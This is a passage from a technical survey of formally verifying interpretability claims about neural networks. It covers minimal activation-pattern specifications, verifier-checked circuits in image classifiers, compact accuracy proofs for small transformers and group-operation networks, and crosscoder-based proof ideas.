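Many neurons in a mined pattern contribute nothing to the proof. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes an algorithm that removes them by freeing one neuron at a time. If Marabou can still prove the label, the neuron stays free. Otherwise, the algorithm fixes it again. This takes one verifier call per neuron. The results below are for the same four-layer MNIST network, starting from δ = 0.99.

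| Digit | Neurons fixed before | Neurons fixed after | Test coverage before | Test coverage after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 751 | 480 | 71.5% | 98.8% |
| 1 | 745 | 491 | 70.1% | 98.6% |
| 4 | 712 | 506 | 75.2% | 97.5% |

The strongest result in this line of work is that, for each of these digits, one proved pattern covers nearly all test images. The starting coverage for digit 1 is lower than the 84% in the 2022 paper, although the network and tolerance are the same. A faster version, which frees random groups of neurons, needed 25 to 33 calls instead of over 700 and reached around 93% coverage.

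A pattern is minimal if freeing any one of its neurons would break the claim. The 480 neurons for digit 0 may not meet this definition, because the algorithm keeps a neuron fixed whenever Marabou fails to finish within five minutes. A class can also have several minimal patterns, so a neuron's presence in one does not show that the neuron is necessary. The small sufficient sets in the previous section had the same weakness.

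To compare the sizes of regions, Geng and colleagues start from a central training image and measure how far each pixel can change on its own before the input stops following the pattern. They multiply these ranges to get the volume of a box. By this estimate, freeing neurons enlarged the region by a factor of 10⁸ for digit 0. Because the box has 784 dimensions, a 2.4% increase in the length of each side is enough to produce that factor. The corners of the box can lie outside the region, so the estimate is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the true volume.

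Coverage is easier to see in ACAS Xu, because one can plot a two-dimensional slice of its inputs. In one such slice, verified balls around three reference points covered 4.2% of the area where the advisory is "weak left". A pattern mined from the whole area covered 26.4%, and letting some of its neurons be either on or off raised this to 32.4%, which still left about two thirds of the area uncovered.

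### Label, class and meaning

Three statements about patterns sound alike but have very different support:

| Statement | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs with this pattern get this label | Every input that follows the pattern for 1 gets the label 1 | Proved for some patterns, refuted for the digit-9 pattern at δ = 0.99 |
| Inputs of this class show this pattern | Images of a 1 follow the pattern for 1 | Observed in most test images, with exceptions |
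| This neuron means this concept | A certain neuron in the pattern detects a vertical stroke | No proof, and only indirect evidence |

The proved statement has the hidden states as its premise and the network's label as its conclusion. A claim such as "this unit fires only on sevens" also starts from the hidden state, but its conclusion is about the image, and the network's label for an image can be wrong. Geng and colleagues show several test images that follow the pattern of a digit other than their official label, and in many cases they think the official label is wrong.

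While nobody can define a class of images formally, the claim that its images show a pattern can only be an observation. A claim about a box of inputs can be proved, as in the two-minute ACAS Xu proof. Work on monitoring networks in use has also moved from observation to proof. The monitor in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (2018) stores the patterns that occurred in training, along with patterns that differ from them in a few neurons, and warns when a new input shows none of these. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) computes sound bounds on the hidden neurons under a limited perturbation and builds the record of patterns from those bounds, which guarantees that an input close enough to the training data never triggers a warning.

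Neither kind of proof establishes much about what a single neuron means. The theorem for digit 1 is about hundreds of neurons together, and most of them are not specific to that digit. At δ = 0.99, each digit's pattern shares between 83% and 91% of its neurons with the pattern of the other digit it overlaps with most. Geng and colleagues leave the interpretation of individual neurons to future work.

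Researchers have also looked for meaning in the on and off patterns of the 8,192 neurons in the fully connected layers of VGG-19, a large image classifier. Heat maps of the important image areas stayed nearly the same when they kept only the neurons in a class's pattern. Attacks also failed to produce misclassified images that still followed the pattern. Patterns in a network of this size cannot currently be verified, so both findings are observations rather than proofs. They also concern whole patterns, not individual neurons.

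Geng, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *NEUROLOGIC*, come closer to a claim about single neurons. In a six-layer language model that classifies the emotions in tweets, they mask a word and link it to a neuron if the neuron then drops below its threshold. This is causal evidence that the word affects the neuron in that tweet, but the neuron may also exceed its threshold in tweets without the word. The method includes no formal proof. On four small non-text benchmarks, the rules it extracted agreed with the network on 90% to 93% of inputs.

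### What a single "on" state leaves out

An on/off pattern does not distinguish an activation of 0.01 from one of 100. Suppose the lead of one class over another is v₁ − v₂, where v₁ and v₂ are activations in the last hidden layer. If both neurons are on, the lead can be positive or negative, so the pattern must also specify the states of other neurons to determine its sign. The thresholds v₁ ≥ 3 and v₂ ≤ 2 would prove a lead of at least 1 on their own. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a single state for all positive values may be too coarse to prove some true properties, and observe that neurons take different ranges of values for different classes.

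Two tools from 2025 use thresholds. For each neuron and class, *NEUROLOGIC* chooses the threshold that maximises the share of the class with activations at or above it plus the share of other inputs with activations below it. In *Prophecy*, Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman (2025) extend the 2019 method so that its decision trees can use real-valued thresholds, and they connect it to Marabou.

In the MNIST examples, threshold rules seem to do better than on/off rules, but the two rules compared apply to different layers. Marabou took 15 seconds to prove a threshold rule for digit 5 that covers 78% of test images of a 5. An on/off rule for digit 2 covers 18%, and Marabou proved it against only six of the nine other digits before timing out on the rest. The threshold rule uses a layer of ten neurons that appears to be the output layer, with one score per digit. It requires the score for 5 to be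 above 2,202.6 and caps every other score except the one for 9 below that, so most of the proof is simple arithmetic on the outputs and reveals little about hidden neurons.

The proofs also cover less than the rules suggest. Gopinath and colleagues restrict each pixel and each neuron in the layer to the range it takes across the training images that follow the rule. If the proof fails, their tool shrinks these ranges, and in the last step only one input remains, for which the proof always succeeds. A proof's coverage therefore depends on the step at which the rule passed, which is worth checking. The rule for digit 5 passed at the first step, before any shrinking.

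They also tried the tool on CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, to predict when CLIP classifies cars and trucks correctly. They did not attempt a proof. A rule with six thresholds on inner neurons was right for every training image it covered, but only 67.0% of the test images it covered. The published percentages imply a test set of 149 images, of which CLIP classified 100 correctly and 49 wrongly, so predicting that CLIP is always correct would be right 67.1% of the time.

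## Circuits in image classifiers checked with a verifier

A circuit is a subset of a network's components that is supposed to produce some behaviour on its own. Researchers usually test this by replacing the activations of all other components and checking on examples that the output hardly changes. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) instead uses a verifier, which can prove that the output hardly changes for every input in a region. Banerjee and colleagues' sufficient sets of last-layer neurons were similar, but their pruned network only had to be robust. Hadad, Katz and Bassan's circuits have to match the original network, and they can leave out components from any layer.

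### Two definitions of a faithful circuit

f(x) is the network's output on input x, and f_C(x; a) is the output of circuit C when the components outside it are fixed at the values a. Substituting these values is called patching, and they are usually zeros or each component's average over some training images.

A circuit is input-robust on a region R, with tolerance δ, if

|f_C(x; a) − f(x)| ≤ δ for every x in R

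Here the input varies and the patch a stays the same. For a patching-robust circuit, the input is a fixed reference image x₀ and the patch varies:

|f_C(x₀; a) − f(x₀)| ≤ δ for every a in H(R)

H(R) is the set of all combinations of values that the outside components take when the full network runs on inputs from R. In the experiments, R contains the images that differ from a test image by at most ε at each pixel. For classifiers, the experiments compare the score of the correct class.

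### Verifying the network and the circuit as one model

Verifiers normally take a single network, but both definitions compare two. Hadad and colleagues therefore stack the full network and a copy restricted to the circuit into one larger model. For input robustness, both halves receive the same input x, and the components outside the circuit have constant values in the copy. With ten classes, the combined model has 20 outputs, and α,β-CROWN has to prove that the two scores for the correct class differ by at most δ.

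To check patching robustness, the copy runs on x₀ while the full network runs on some z in R. Extra connections carry the activations of components outside the circuit from the full network into the copy. Since z can be anything in R, one query covers every patch in H(R). A three-branch version checks both properties at once.

The pairing adds some looseness, because the verifier relaxes each unstable neuron twice. Suppose the circuit keeps h₁ = max(0, s), where s is between −2 and 1. The two copies of h₁ are always equal, but with the chord as the upper function for one copy and αs as the lower function for the other, their difference is at most

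(s + 2)/3 − αs

The best choice is α = 1/3, which gives an upper bound of 2/3, so linear functions alone couldn't prove that this neuron agrees with itself to within a tolerance of 0.5. Splitting on whether the first copy is on or off gives a tight enough bound. If it is off, it equals 0 and the second copy is at least 0. If it is on, it equals s and the second copy is at least s, so the difference is at most 0 in both cases.

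### Patches the network can actually produce

The set H(R) is usually smaller than the box formed by the neurons' separate ranges. In an example using the unit u again, the network's output is u's activation, x₁ lies between −1 and 0, and the circuit leaves out h₁ and h₂. Each of these two neurons ranges from 0 to 1 on this region, but no input turns on both. The reachable pairs (h₁, h₂) therefore form an L, with arms from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and from (0, 0) to (0, 1), while the box is the whole square.

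On the L, the pre-activation h₁ + h₂ − 1 is never above 0, so u outputs 0, as it does in the full network. The circuit is therefore patching-robust with a tolerance of 0. At the corner (1, 1) of the square, a combination that never occurs, u would output 1, so a check over the box would reject the circuit for any tolerance below 1.

Mean patching can also use impossible values. If the inputs are spread evenly over the region, h₁ and h₂ both average 1/12, but no input in the region produces the patch (1/12, 1/12) because the two neurons are never on together. Zeros are possible here, but they wouldn't be for a neuron that is on throughout the region.

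The paired encoding takes both values from the same z, so it describes the L exactly. But the relaxation encloses the L in a larger shape, so the verifier still has to split the region to prove that u always outputs 0.

### Circuits found by sampling and by proof

To find a circuit, Hadad and colleagues start with the whole network and go through its components one at a time, from the last layer to the first. They remove a component only if the remaining circuit still agrees with the network. In the sampling version, it has to agree on three correctly handled test images, which come from a single class in the classification tasks. In the verified version, α,β-CROWN has to prove agreement for every image within ε of any of those three. Both versions set removed components to zero. α,β-CROWN then checks the finished circuits from the sampling version over the same regions.

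The components are neurons for MNIST and convolutional filters for the other datasets. A convolutional filter is a small detector that a layer applies across the whole image. GTSRB contains photographs of German traffic signs. TaxiNet contains synthetic runway images, from which a network predicts a control value for a taxiing aircraft.

| Dataset | Components | ε | Mean size, sampled | Sampled circuits that hold on the whole region | Mean size, verified | Mean time, verified |
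|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72 | 0.015 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 2,971 s |
| MNIST | 34 | 0.01 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 612 s |
| GTSRB | 48 | 0.001 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 991 s |
| TaxiNet | 8 | 0.005 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 180 s |

The sampling version took under a second per circuit. All the verified circuits hold on the whole region by construction, because the search only accepts removals that pass the same test. The more informative results are that most sampled circuits fail and that the verified ones are only 2% to 26% larger. However, the sampling version is a weak baseline because it doesn't test any inputs around the three images. Adding a few adversarial images from the region at each step might catch many of the failures with far less computation, but Hadad and colleagues don't report such a comparison.

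The results also depend heavily on ε. On MNIST, 46% of sampled circuits hold at ε = 0.005 and none at 0.05. Over the same range, the verified circuits grow from 14.5 to 28.8 of the 34 neurons. On TaxiNet at ε = 0.01, the verified circuits keep an average of 7.9 of the 8 filters, so they are faithful but hardly simpler than the network.

For patching robustness, the comparison is between circuits found with zero patching, with mean patching, and with a proof over all reachable patches.

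| Dataset | ε | δ | Zero patching: size, share that hold | Mean patching: size, share that hold | Verified: size, time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 0.1 | 65.1, 46.4% | 64.1, 33.3% | 65.6, 5,409 s |
| MNIST | 0.01 | 0.5 | 20.0, 58.0% | 19.2, 55.7% | 17.0, 715 s |
| GTSRB | 0.005 | 2.0 | 32.6, 38.0% | 33.4, 40.5% | 34.3, 2,907 s |
| TaxiNet | 0.01 | 0.92 | 5.8, 57.1% | 5.4, 63.3% | 5.4, 176 s |

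These shares exclude cases where the final check timed out, which were 31% of all cases on CIFAR-10. The true share for zero patching on CIFAR-10 could be anywhere from 32% to 63%, depending on how those cases would have turned out. For the input-robustness results, at most 5% of checks timed out.

On MNIST, the verified circuits are smaller than the others, even though the test is stricter. This is probably because the patches come from images very close to x₀, so a patched neuron keeps nearly its original value, whereas zero patching sets it to 0. If ε were 0, the patch would be exactly what the network computes on x₀, and even an empty circuit would pass. At ε = 0.005, the mean verified size on MNIST falls to 11.3 neurons. In a separate experiment that required both kinds of robustness with δ = 2, one run ended with an empty circuit, which Hadad and colleagues excluded. In that run, the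 network's own score for the correct digit must have varied by no more than 2 across the region.

A small patching region therefore only weakly tests whether the components outside the circuit matter. A neuron could carry most of the evidence that an image is a 7 and still be left out, because every patch preserves that evidence. Interpretability researchers often patch with activations from an input on which the model should behave differently. The definition allows this if R includes images of other digits, but the proofs would probably be much harder.

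### Grades of minimality

Smaller circuits are generally easier to interpret, so the search should remove as much as it can. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four grades of minimality, using a toy network with two input bits, x₁ and x₂. It has six components:

v₁ = x₂  v₂ = v₃ = x₁  v₄ = v₅ = x₁ XOR x₂  v₆ = 0

The output is the XOR of all six, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. The duplicates cancel, so the output is always x₂.

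| Grade | Condition on a faithful circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some component breaks it | All six components |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components | v₁ |

(The paper's own example of a circuit that is only quasi-minimal, v₁ to v₅, is in fact locally minimal, because removing any one of the five changes the output.)

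A binary search finds a quasi-minimal circuit using a number of queries that grows logarithmically with the number of components. The greedy search described above needs one query per component. Repeating it until no single component can be removed yields a locally minimal circuit, but in the worst case the number of queries grows with the square of the number of components. The resulting circuit can still be larger than necessary. For example, if the search starts from v₁, v₂ and v₃, no component can be removed alone, although v₂ and v₃ could be removed together.

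A single greedy pass yields a subset-minimal circuit if faithfulness is monotonic, meaning that adding components to a faithful circuit never breaks it. To see why, suppose the final circuit contains a smaller faithful one, and pick a component that is only in the final circuit. When the search tried to remove this component, everything in the smaller circuit was still present. By monotonicity, the circuit would have stayed faithful without the component, so the search would have removed it.

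Hadad and colleagues prove that faithfulness is monotonic under three conditions. The test must require both input robustness and patching robustness, the patching region must contain the input region, and H must be closed under concatenation. The last condition means that if some components' values come from one input and the rest from another, some single input in the region must produce the whole combination.

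The network with u doesn't meet this condition, because h₁ and h₂ can each reach 1 but never together, and so greedy search fails on it. Suppose the tolerance is 0.5 and u always stays in the circuit. If the search removes only h₂, the circuit can compute h₁ = 1 from its own input and receive h₂ = 1 as a patch, so u outputs 1 instead of 0. Removing only h₁ fails in the same way. The search keeps both, although removing both at once would leave a faithful circuit.

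Closure is very hard to satisfy in deeper networks. The first layer's values determine each second-layer unit's value, so the two can be combined freely only if that unit is constant on the region. The theorem is therefore of little use for ordinary networks with several hidden layers, and Hadad and colleagues don't report checking the condition in their experiments.

One could restore monotonicity by letting patches range over the box that IBP computes for the patching region. Any value that a restored component computes would already lie within its IBP range, so adding the component to the circuit could not produce a new output. However, the test would then include impossible combinations such as (1, 1), and the circuits would probably be larger.

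To find the smallest possible circuit, Hadad and colleagues look for blocking sets, groups of components whose removal from the full network breaks faithfulness. If faithfulness is monotonic, every faithful circuit must contain at least one member of each blocking set. The smallest set of components that includes a member of every blocking set is then a cardinally minimal circuit. Using only some of the blocking sets gives a lower limit on its size. On 50 MNIST images, with blocking sets of up to three neurons, no greedy circuit was smaller than this limit, and some matched it. Each image took thousands of verifier queries.

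### Removals the verifier cannot prove

The search removes a component only if the verifier proves that the smaller circuit is faithful. As with Geng and colleagues' minimal patterns, a loose bound or a timeout can therefore leave the circuit larger than necessary but can't make it unfaithful.

The finished circuit doesn't show whether a component was kept because the verifier found a counterexample or because it could not decide. The argument for subset-minimality also fails, because it assumes that every rejected removal would have made the circuit unfaithful.

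Hadad and colleagues give timeout rates for the checks of finished circuits, but not for the removal steps. On MNIST at ε = 0.05, the search took 1,700 seconds, or 50 seconds per neuron, and branch and bound was limited to 45 seconds per query. A removal may need several queries, so we can't tell from these times how many timed out, but timeouts could explain part of the increase to 28.8 neurons. Publishing the result of each removal attempt with the circuit would help.

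The lower limit from blocking sets can come out higher than the size of the smallest circuit if it counts groups on which the verifier timed out. Only groups with an actual counterexample should count as blocking sets.

### What agreement of outputs leaves open

The main agreement measure compares only the scores for the correct class. Suppose the network gives an image of a 7 a score of 7 for the correct digit and 3 for the digit 1, while the circuit gives 6 and 9. The circuit passes with δ = 2 but labels the image as a 1. When Hadad and colleagues used a measure on MNIST that limits the change in all ten scores to 4, the verified circuits grew from 15.8 to 28.1 neurons. With a measure that only required the correct class to keep half its lead over the runner-up, they shrank to 12.0. Circuit size for the same network and images therefore depends heavily on the measure.

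The networks are also small. The MNIST network has 10,479 parameters, and the largest search covered 72 filters. For CIFAR-10, finding one circuit took about 50 minutes with input robustness and 90 minutes with patching robustness, and the circuit applied only to inputs near three images. The search left out the fully connected layers of the convolutional networks. Finding circuits in language models, such as the one for indirect objects in GPT-2, is a far larger problem.

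Even perfect agreement doesn't show what a component represents. In the toy network, v₁ gives the right output by copying x₂, while v₂ and v₄ together give the same output by combining x₁ with x₁ XOR x₂. Both circuits are correct on every input, but they would lead to different accounts of how the network works.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR and tested every possible circuit in it. Of these, 85 reproduced XOR perfectly on the validation data. Each had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations, where an interpretation assigns a logic gate to every neuron. A proof over a continuous region might rule out some of these circuits, but there is no reason to expect only one to remain.

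Differences between circuits can also be misleading. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) extracted 75 circuits from five language models for one copying task, varying how common the copied words were. The circuits for rare and common words had different connections, but tests found no reliable evidence that they worked differently. Accuracy was up to 85 percentage points higher when the evaluation kept all outgoing connections of the selected components than when it kept only the selected connections. Hadad and colleagues select whole neurons and filters, so their proofs don't identify which connections between these components matter. *Certified Circuits* instead uses random subsets of the data to certify that the choice of components is stable.

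Hadad and colleagues try to interpret one filter, which appeared in the verified circuit for some bird pictures but not in the sampled one. On an adversarial version of one picture, this filter responded positively to the lower part of the image, where most of the adversarial change was. The three first-layer filters common to both circuits responded negatively or weakly there. They suggest that the extra filter may stabilise the signal. This is a reasonable guess, but it is based on one image, and the proof contains no bound on when the filter responds.

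A proof can test an interpretation directly if it compares the circuit with a written program as well as with the network. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) does this for small transformer circuits that choose a closing quotation mark or bracket. For each of the two tasks, a solver proved that the circuit makes the same choice as the program on all 128 inputs. Another proof, at the scale of GPT-2, covered 1,280 fixed prompts, but Somani first replaced attention heads with programs and retrained their outputs, so the proof verifies a modified model and does not explain the original.

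## Small transformers whose interpretation is turned into a proof

A verifier such as α,β-CROWN applies the same rules to every network, regardless of what researchers have learned about how it works. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used such knowledge to design their proofs. They trained small transformers to output the largest of four numbers, worked out how the networks do it, and proved lower bounds on their accuracy over all possible inputs. They call a proof compact if it takes much less computation than running the network on every input. The final theorem concerns accuracy, but proving it requires bounds on inner quantities such as attention scores.

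### How the networks find the largest number

A transformer takes a sequence of tokens, here four whole numbers from 0 to 63. An attention head gives each token an attention score and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, each proportional to e raised to the power of the score. It then uses the weights to average information from the tokens. These networks have one layer with one head and no ReLUs. At the last position, they compute an output score for each of the 64 possible answers and choose the answer with the highest score.

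Gross and colleagues trained 151 of these networks from different random starting points, using less than 2.5% of the 16.8 million possible sequences. The networks average 99.92% accuracy over all sequences.

Because there is only one layer, one can multiply the weight matrices and read the results as tables. The first table gives each number's attention score for each possible last number in the sequence. The score rises by about 1.24 each time the number goes up by one, almost regardless of the last number, so each number gets about 3.4 times the weight of the number just below it. The second table shows how much the head adds to each possible answer when it attends to a given number. For numbers above about 6, the largest addition goes to the number itself, so the head copies what it attends to. Only about one sequence in 7,000 consists entirely of numbers below 7. A number's position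 hardly matters, and neither does the direct path, which carries the last number to the output without passing through the head.

On the sequence (50, 54, 53, 48), these figures give 54 about 77% of the weight and 53 about 22%, so 54 should win.

Gross and colleagues also tested this account by deleting parts of the model that shouldn't matter if the account is right. When they removed the effect of position on the attention scores, average accuracy was 99.93%, practically unchanged.

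### Setting unexplained parts to their worst values

The proofs replace this kind of deletion with a worst-case ablation, which sets every unexplained part to the value that does the most harm. If the network still gives the right answer, it must also give the right answer when those parts have their real values.

A simplified version of the calculation shows how this works. Suppose the head puts a weight of at least w on the largest number. Copying that number gives the right answer a lead of at least A over every other answer. Attending to any other number can set the right answer back by at most B, and the direct path by at most C. Then

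lead ≥ w·A − (1 − w)·B − C

In one of the networks, A is typically about 7 and B about 43. If the other three numbers are all at least 3 below the largest, w is at least 0.93 and the lead is at least 3.5 − C, which is enough if C is small. If they are only guaranteed to be at least 1 below the largest, w may be as low as 0.53, and the bound drops to about −16 − C.

The real network gets nearly all such sequences right. The bound fails because it assumes that every smaller number favours the most harmful wrong answer by the full 43, whereas a number mostly favours itself, by about 22 over the average alternative. The proved accuracy is the share of sequences that Gross and colleagues can prove the network gets right, and they count all others as errors.

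The program that computes this share returns a valid lower bound on accuracy for any weights in this architecture. If the interpretation were wrong, the bound would probably be very low, but it would still be valid, because the interpretation only determines how the program divides up the calculation.

### From 99.92% to almost nothing

The simplest proof runs the network on all 16.8 million sequences. It gives the exact accuracy, but takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations.

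The "cubic" proof relies on the head computing a weighted average. For a given largest number and last number, the worst case is always one in which the other numbers all equal either the most harmful candidate or the largest number, so the program only needs to check sequences with at most three different numbers. For (50, 54, 53, 48), these are sequences that contain 54 and 48 and at most one of 50 and 53. The proof is named for the number of combinations to check, which is around 64³.

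The "sub-cubic" proofs avoid even these triples. They group together all numbers far enough below the largest one, much as in the calculation with A, B and C, and take the worst case of the direct path separately. Gross and colleagues tried 100 variants. Some also replace tables with low-rank approximations, which are sums of a few simple patterns, and the program then has to bound the remainder.

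| Proof | Average accuracy proved | Approximate operations |
|---|---|---|
| Every sequence | 0.9992 | 140 trillion |
| Cubic | 0.9531 | 34 million |
| Sub-cubic | 0.702 | 2 million |
| Sub-cubic without the mean-and-difference step | 0.349 | 2 million |
| Sub-cubic, low-rank attention scores | 0.675 | 4 million |
| Sub-cubic, low-rank direct path | 0.633 | 2 million |
| The same, with the remainder bounded by singular values only | 0.0000034 | 2 million |

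The cubic proof is the most impressive, since it loses less than five percentage points and takes about four million times less computation than running the model on every input. The low-rank versions save no computation at this size and would do so only with a larger vocabulary and wider networks.

The last bound amounts to about 57 of the 16.8 million sequences. These are probably among the 64 sequences of four equal numbers, such as (30, 30, 30, 30), because the algorithm handles those separately. For all other sequences, the worst case of the direct path was apparently enough to overturn the right answer.

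The advantage over running every input grows quickly with sequence length. For networks that find the largest of 20 numbers, the cubic method proved an average accuracy of 88.4% in under two minutes. Running every sequence would take about 2⁷⁰ times as much computation as training GPT-3.

### The mean-and-difference step

One algebraic step raises the sub-cubic bound from 34.9% to 70.2%. Suppose the right answer's lead over a wrong answer y is f(x, y) + g(y, z), where x is the last number in the sequence and z is the largest. Finding the exact minimum requires checking every combination of x, y and z. Minimising f and g separately takes far less work, but it allows y to have one value in f and another in g. The same error arose with x₂ when IBP was used to bound the unit u.

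Take an example in which x, y and z can each be 0 or 1:

| | f at x = 0 | f at x = 1 | Mean of f over x | g at z = 0 | g at z = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y = 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 12 | 13 |
| y = 1 | 10 | 12 | 11 | 2 | 3 |

The true minimum of the sum is 12. Minimizing each function separately gives 0 for f, at y = 0, and 2 for g, at y = 1, which proves only that the sum is at least 2.

Now write m(y) for the mean of f over x, and add and subtract it:

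f(x, y) + g(y, z) = [m(y) + g(y, z)] + [f(x, y) − m(y)]

The minimum of a sum is never less than the sum of the minima, so we can minimise the two brackets separately. The first bracket takes the values 12.5, 13.5, 13 and 14, so its minimum is 12.5, and the second has a minimum of −1. The sum is therefore at least 11.5, and we still consider at most two variables at a time.

In this example, f rises by about 10 when y changes from 0 to 1, while g falls by 10. Minimizing f and g separately discards this correlation. The first bracket keeps it, because m and g are evaluated at the same y. The second bracket can still be minimized at a different y, but its value only ranges from −1 to 1, so little is lost.

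The inequality holds with any function of y in place of the mean, but the bound is good only if f depends much more on y than on x. Otherwise, the step can make the bound worse. The interpretation helps in choosing where to apply the step. In these networks, the direct path's effect on each answer hardly depends on the last number, so its mean over last numbers is a good summary. The benefit is smaller for longer sequences, and with 20 numbers the step raises the bound only from 48.6% to 56.1%.

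### Small errors without structure

The table of attention scores is the product of four matrices. It consists almost entirely of one pattern, in which larger numbers get higher scores. The singular value of this pattern, which measures its strength, is about 620 times the next largest.

To avoid multiplying the matrices out, Gross and colleagues separated the strongest patterns from each one and then bounded the product of the four remainders. The remainders look like random noise. In one network, their product changes the difference between two numbers' attention scores by at most 1.85. On this scale, a step from one number to the next is worth about 7, so the real error is about a quarter of a step. The bounds on it are much larger:

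| Method | Limit on the error | In steps between numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the matrices out and look | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Bound row differences after combining the four matrices into two | 7.94 | 1.1 |
| Largest singular value of the product | 10.7 | 1.5 |
| Largest singular values of the four matrices, multiplied | 43 | 6 |
| Bound row differences through all four matrices | 97 | 14 |
| Frobenius norms of the four matrices, multiplied | 2,732 | 390 |

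The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. An error bound of 390 steps proves nothing, because the numbers only go up to 63 and an error that large could reverse the order of any two of them.

The looser methods assume that the worst direction of each matrix lines up with the worst direction of the next. The real matrices don't line up, but Gross and colleagues found no way to show this except by multiplying them out. The remainders are noise, with no recognisable structure that could be used to prove that the errors partly cancel, so the proof has to allow for the worst combination. Gross and colleagues call this the problem of compounding structureless errors. Bounding the attention scores without multiplying any of the large matrices, which requires the row-difference method through all four, lowered the proved accuracy from 67.5% to 31.6%.

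The row-difference method multiplies the absolute values of one matrix by the ranges in the next, almost the same rule that makes intervals widen from layer to layer in automatic bound propagation. Knowing how the network works reduces this widening because the large, structured part can be removed first, but the bounds on the rest still grow in the same way.

### Rival explanations of group-operation networks

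In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) used compact proofs to compare explanations. They trained 100 networks, each with one hidden layer of ReLUs, to take two of the 120 possible rearrangements of five objects and output the rearrangement that results from doing one after the other.

Earlier researchers had explained such networks in two ways. Chughtai and colleagues (2023) observed that each neuron's weights come from matrices that represent the rearrangements, and proposed that the network multiplies these matrices. Stander and colleagues (2024) observed that each neuron's weights are nearly constant on cosets (equal-sized blocks of related rearrangements), and proposed an algorithm based on these blocks.

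Wu and colleagues found a more detailed structure, which can be described using five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four-dimensional space. (For four objects, the points would be the corners of an ordinary tetrahedron.) Each rearrangement of the five objects corresponds to a rotation or reflection that rearranges the points in the same way. In the simplest case, there are 25 neurons, one for each ordered pair of points. When all the neurons follow this scheme exactly, the score of a candidate answer depends only on how it differs from the right answer, not on which two rearrangements the network received.

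This symmetry makes a short proof possible. The program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. Running this network on a single input pair gives the right answer's lead, M, for all 14,400 pairs. For each pair, the program then computes an upper limit, L, on how much the differences between the real and idealised networks could reduce this lead. If M is greater than L, the real network must be right on that pair. This is again a worst-case ablation, because L is calculated as if everything the explanation leaves out reduced the lead as much as possible.

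The new explanation gave an average accuracy bound of 50.4% and took 0.75 seconds per network, compared with 2.20 seconds for running every pair. About half the networks had bounds near 100%, and nearly all the others had 0%. Wu and colleagues inspected the networks and found that 45 didn't fit the explanation, for example because some pairs of points had no neuron. The bounds for those 45 averaged about 0%, while the other 55 averaged 91.7%.

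The split is less independent as evidence than it looks, because the program explicitly checks some of the conditions that these 45 networks violate. The split was still useful, because the failed proofs showed Wu and colleagues that they didn't understand those networks.

The coset explanation gave a bound of 0% for every network. It specifies that weights are nearly constant within each block but not what the constants are, and the worst case over everything it leaves unspecified was always larger than the lead.

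The vacuous bound does not show that the coset explanation is false. Wu and colleagues report that all the networks they examined have both properties that the earlier researchers observed. They also prove that a single set of weights has both properties exactly when it has the new point structure. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, describe the two earlier mechanisms as mutually inconsistent, but the observations behind them are compatible. The earlier explanations lacked an account of how the neurons work together. Wu and colleagues therefore treat a tight bound as strong evidence for an explanation but don't treat a vacuous one as strong evidence against it. They add that their worst-case assumptions for the coset proof may have been harsher than necessary.

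Wu and colleagues also show that passing some experimental tests is only weak evidence for an explanation, even if failing them could have refuted it. Stander and colleagues had supported the coset explanation by modifying trained networks, for example by swapping the weights for the two inputs or replacing the ReLU with an absolute value. Wu and colleagues repeated these changes on networks trained to add numbers modulo 53. The coset explanation can't apply there, because 53 is prime and the group has no blocks of the required kind, yet each change had an effect in the same direction as in the original experiments. For example, swapping the input weights reduced accuracy from 99.55% to 3.85%, compared with a drop from 99.99% to 1% in the original experiment.

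### Crosscoder features

Gross et al. and Wu et al. wrote their proofs by hand for one task and architecture. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to automate such proofs. A crosscoder is an auxiliary network that rewrites the activations in many layers of a model as sums of a few features from one shared list. The main experiments used TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a small language model that writes English stories, and a crosscoder with 1,536 features that covers 17 places in the model. The goal is to prove that the model has a low loss on a given dataset. Because the dataset is finite, running the model on all of it would give the exact loss.

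The proof would follow the crosscoder's approximation through the model. Suppose it is off by at most ε at one layer, and that the next layer can magnify differences by a factor of at most K. The limit for the next layer is then

new limit = K·ε + the error in predicting this layer from the features

Small errors can also compound. If K is 3 and each layer adds an error of 0.1, the limit grows from 0.1 to 0.4, 1.3 and 4.0 over four layers.

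Part of the error added at each layer comes from interactions between features. If only one feature affected each neuron, a program could compute each feature's effect separately and add them up. When several features affect the same neuron, the nonlinearity mixes their effects. The proof therefore keeps the feature with the largest effect on each neuron and counts the others as error. In ordinary crosscoders, that feature accounted for only 30% of the total absolute input from features, averaged over neurons, layers and data.

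One can train a crosscoder to reduce this error. Adding a penalty on the smaller features raised the share of the largest one to 60% with almost no loss of reconstruction quality, and to 80% with a 20% higher reconstruction error. In the second layer, keeping only the largest feature at each neuron preserved 63% of the full reconstruction's performance with a moderate penalty and 10% without one. The features also remained about as easy to label. In a separate test, GPT-4o's descriptions of them picked out 88% of the tokens that activated a feature, compared with 90% for the ordinary crosscoder.

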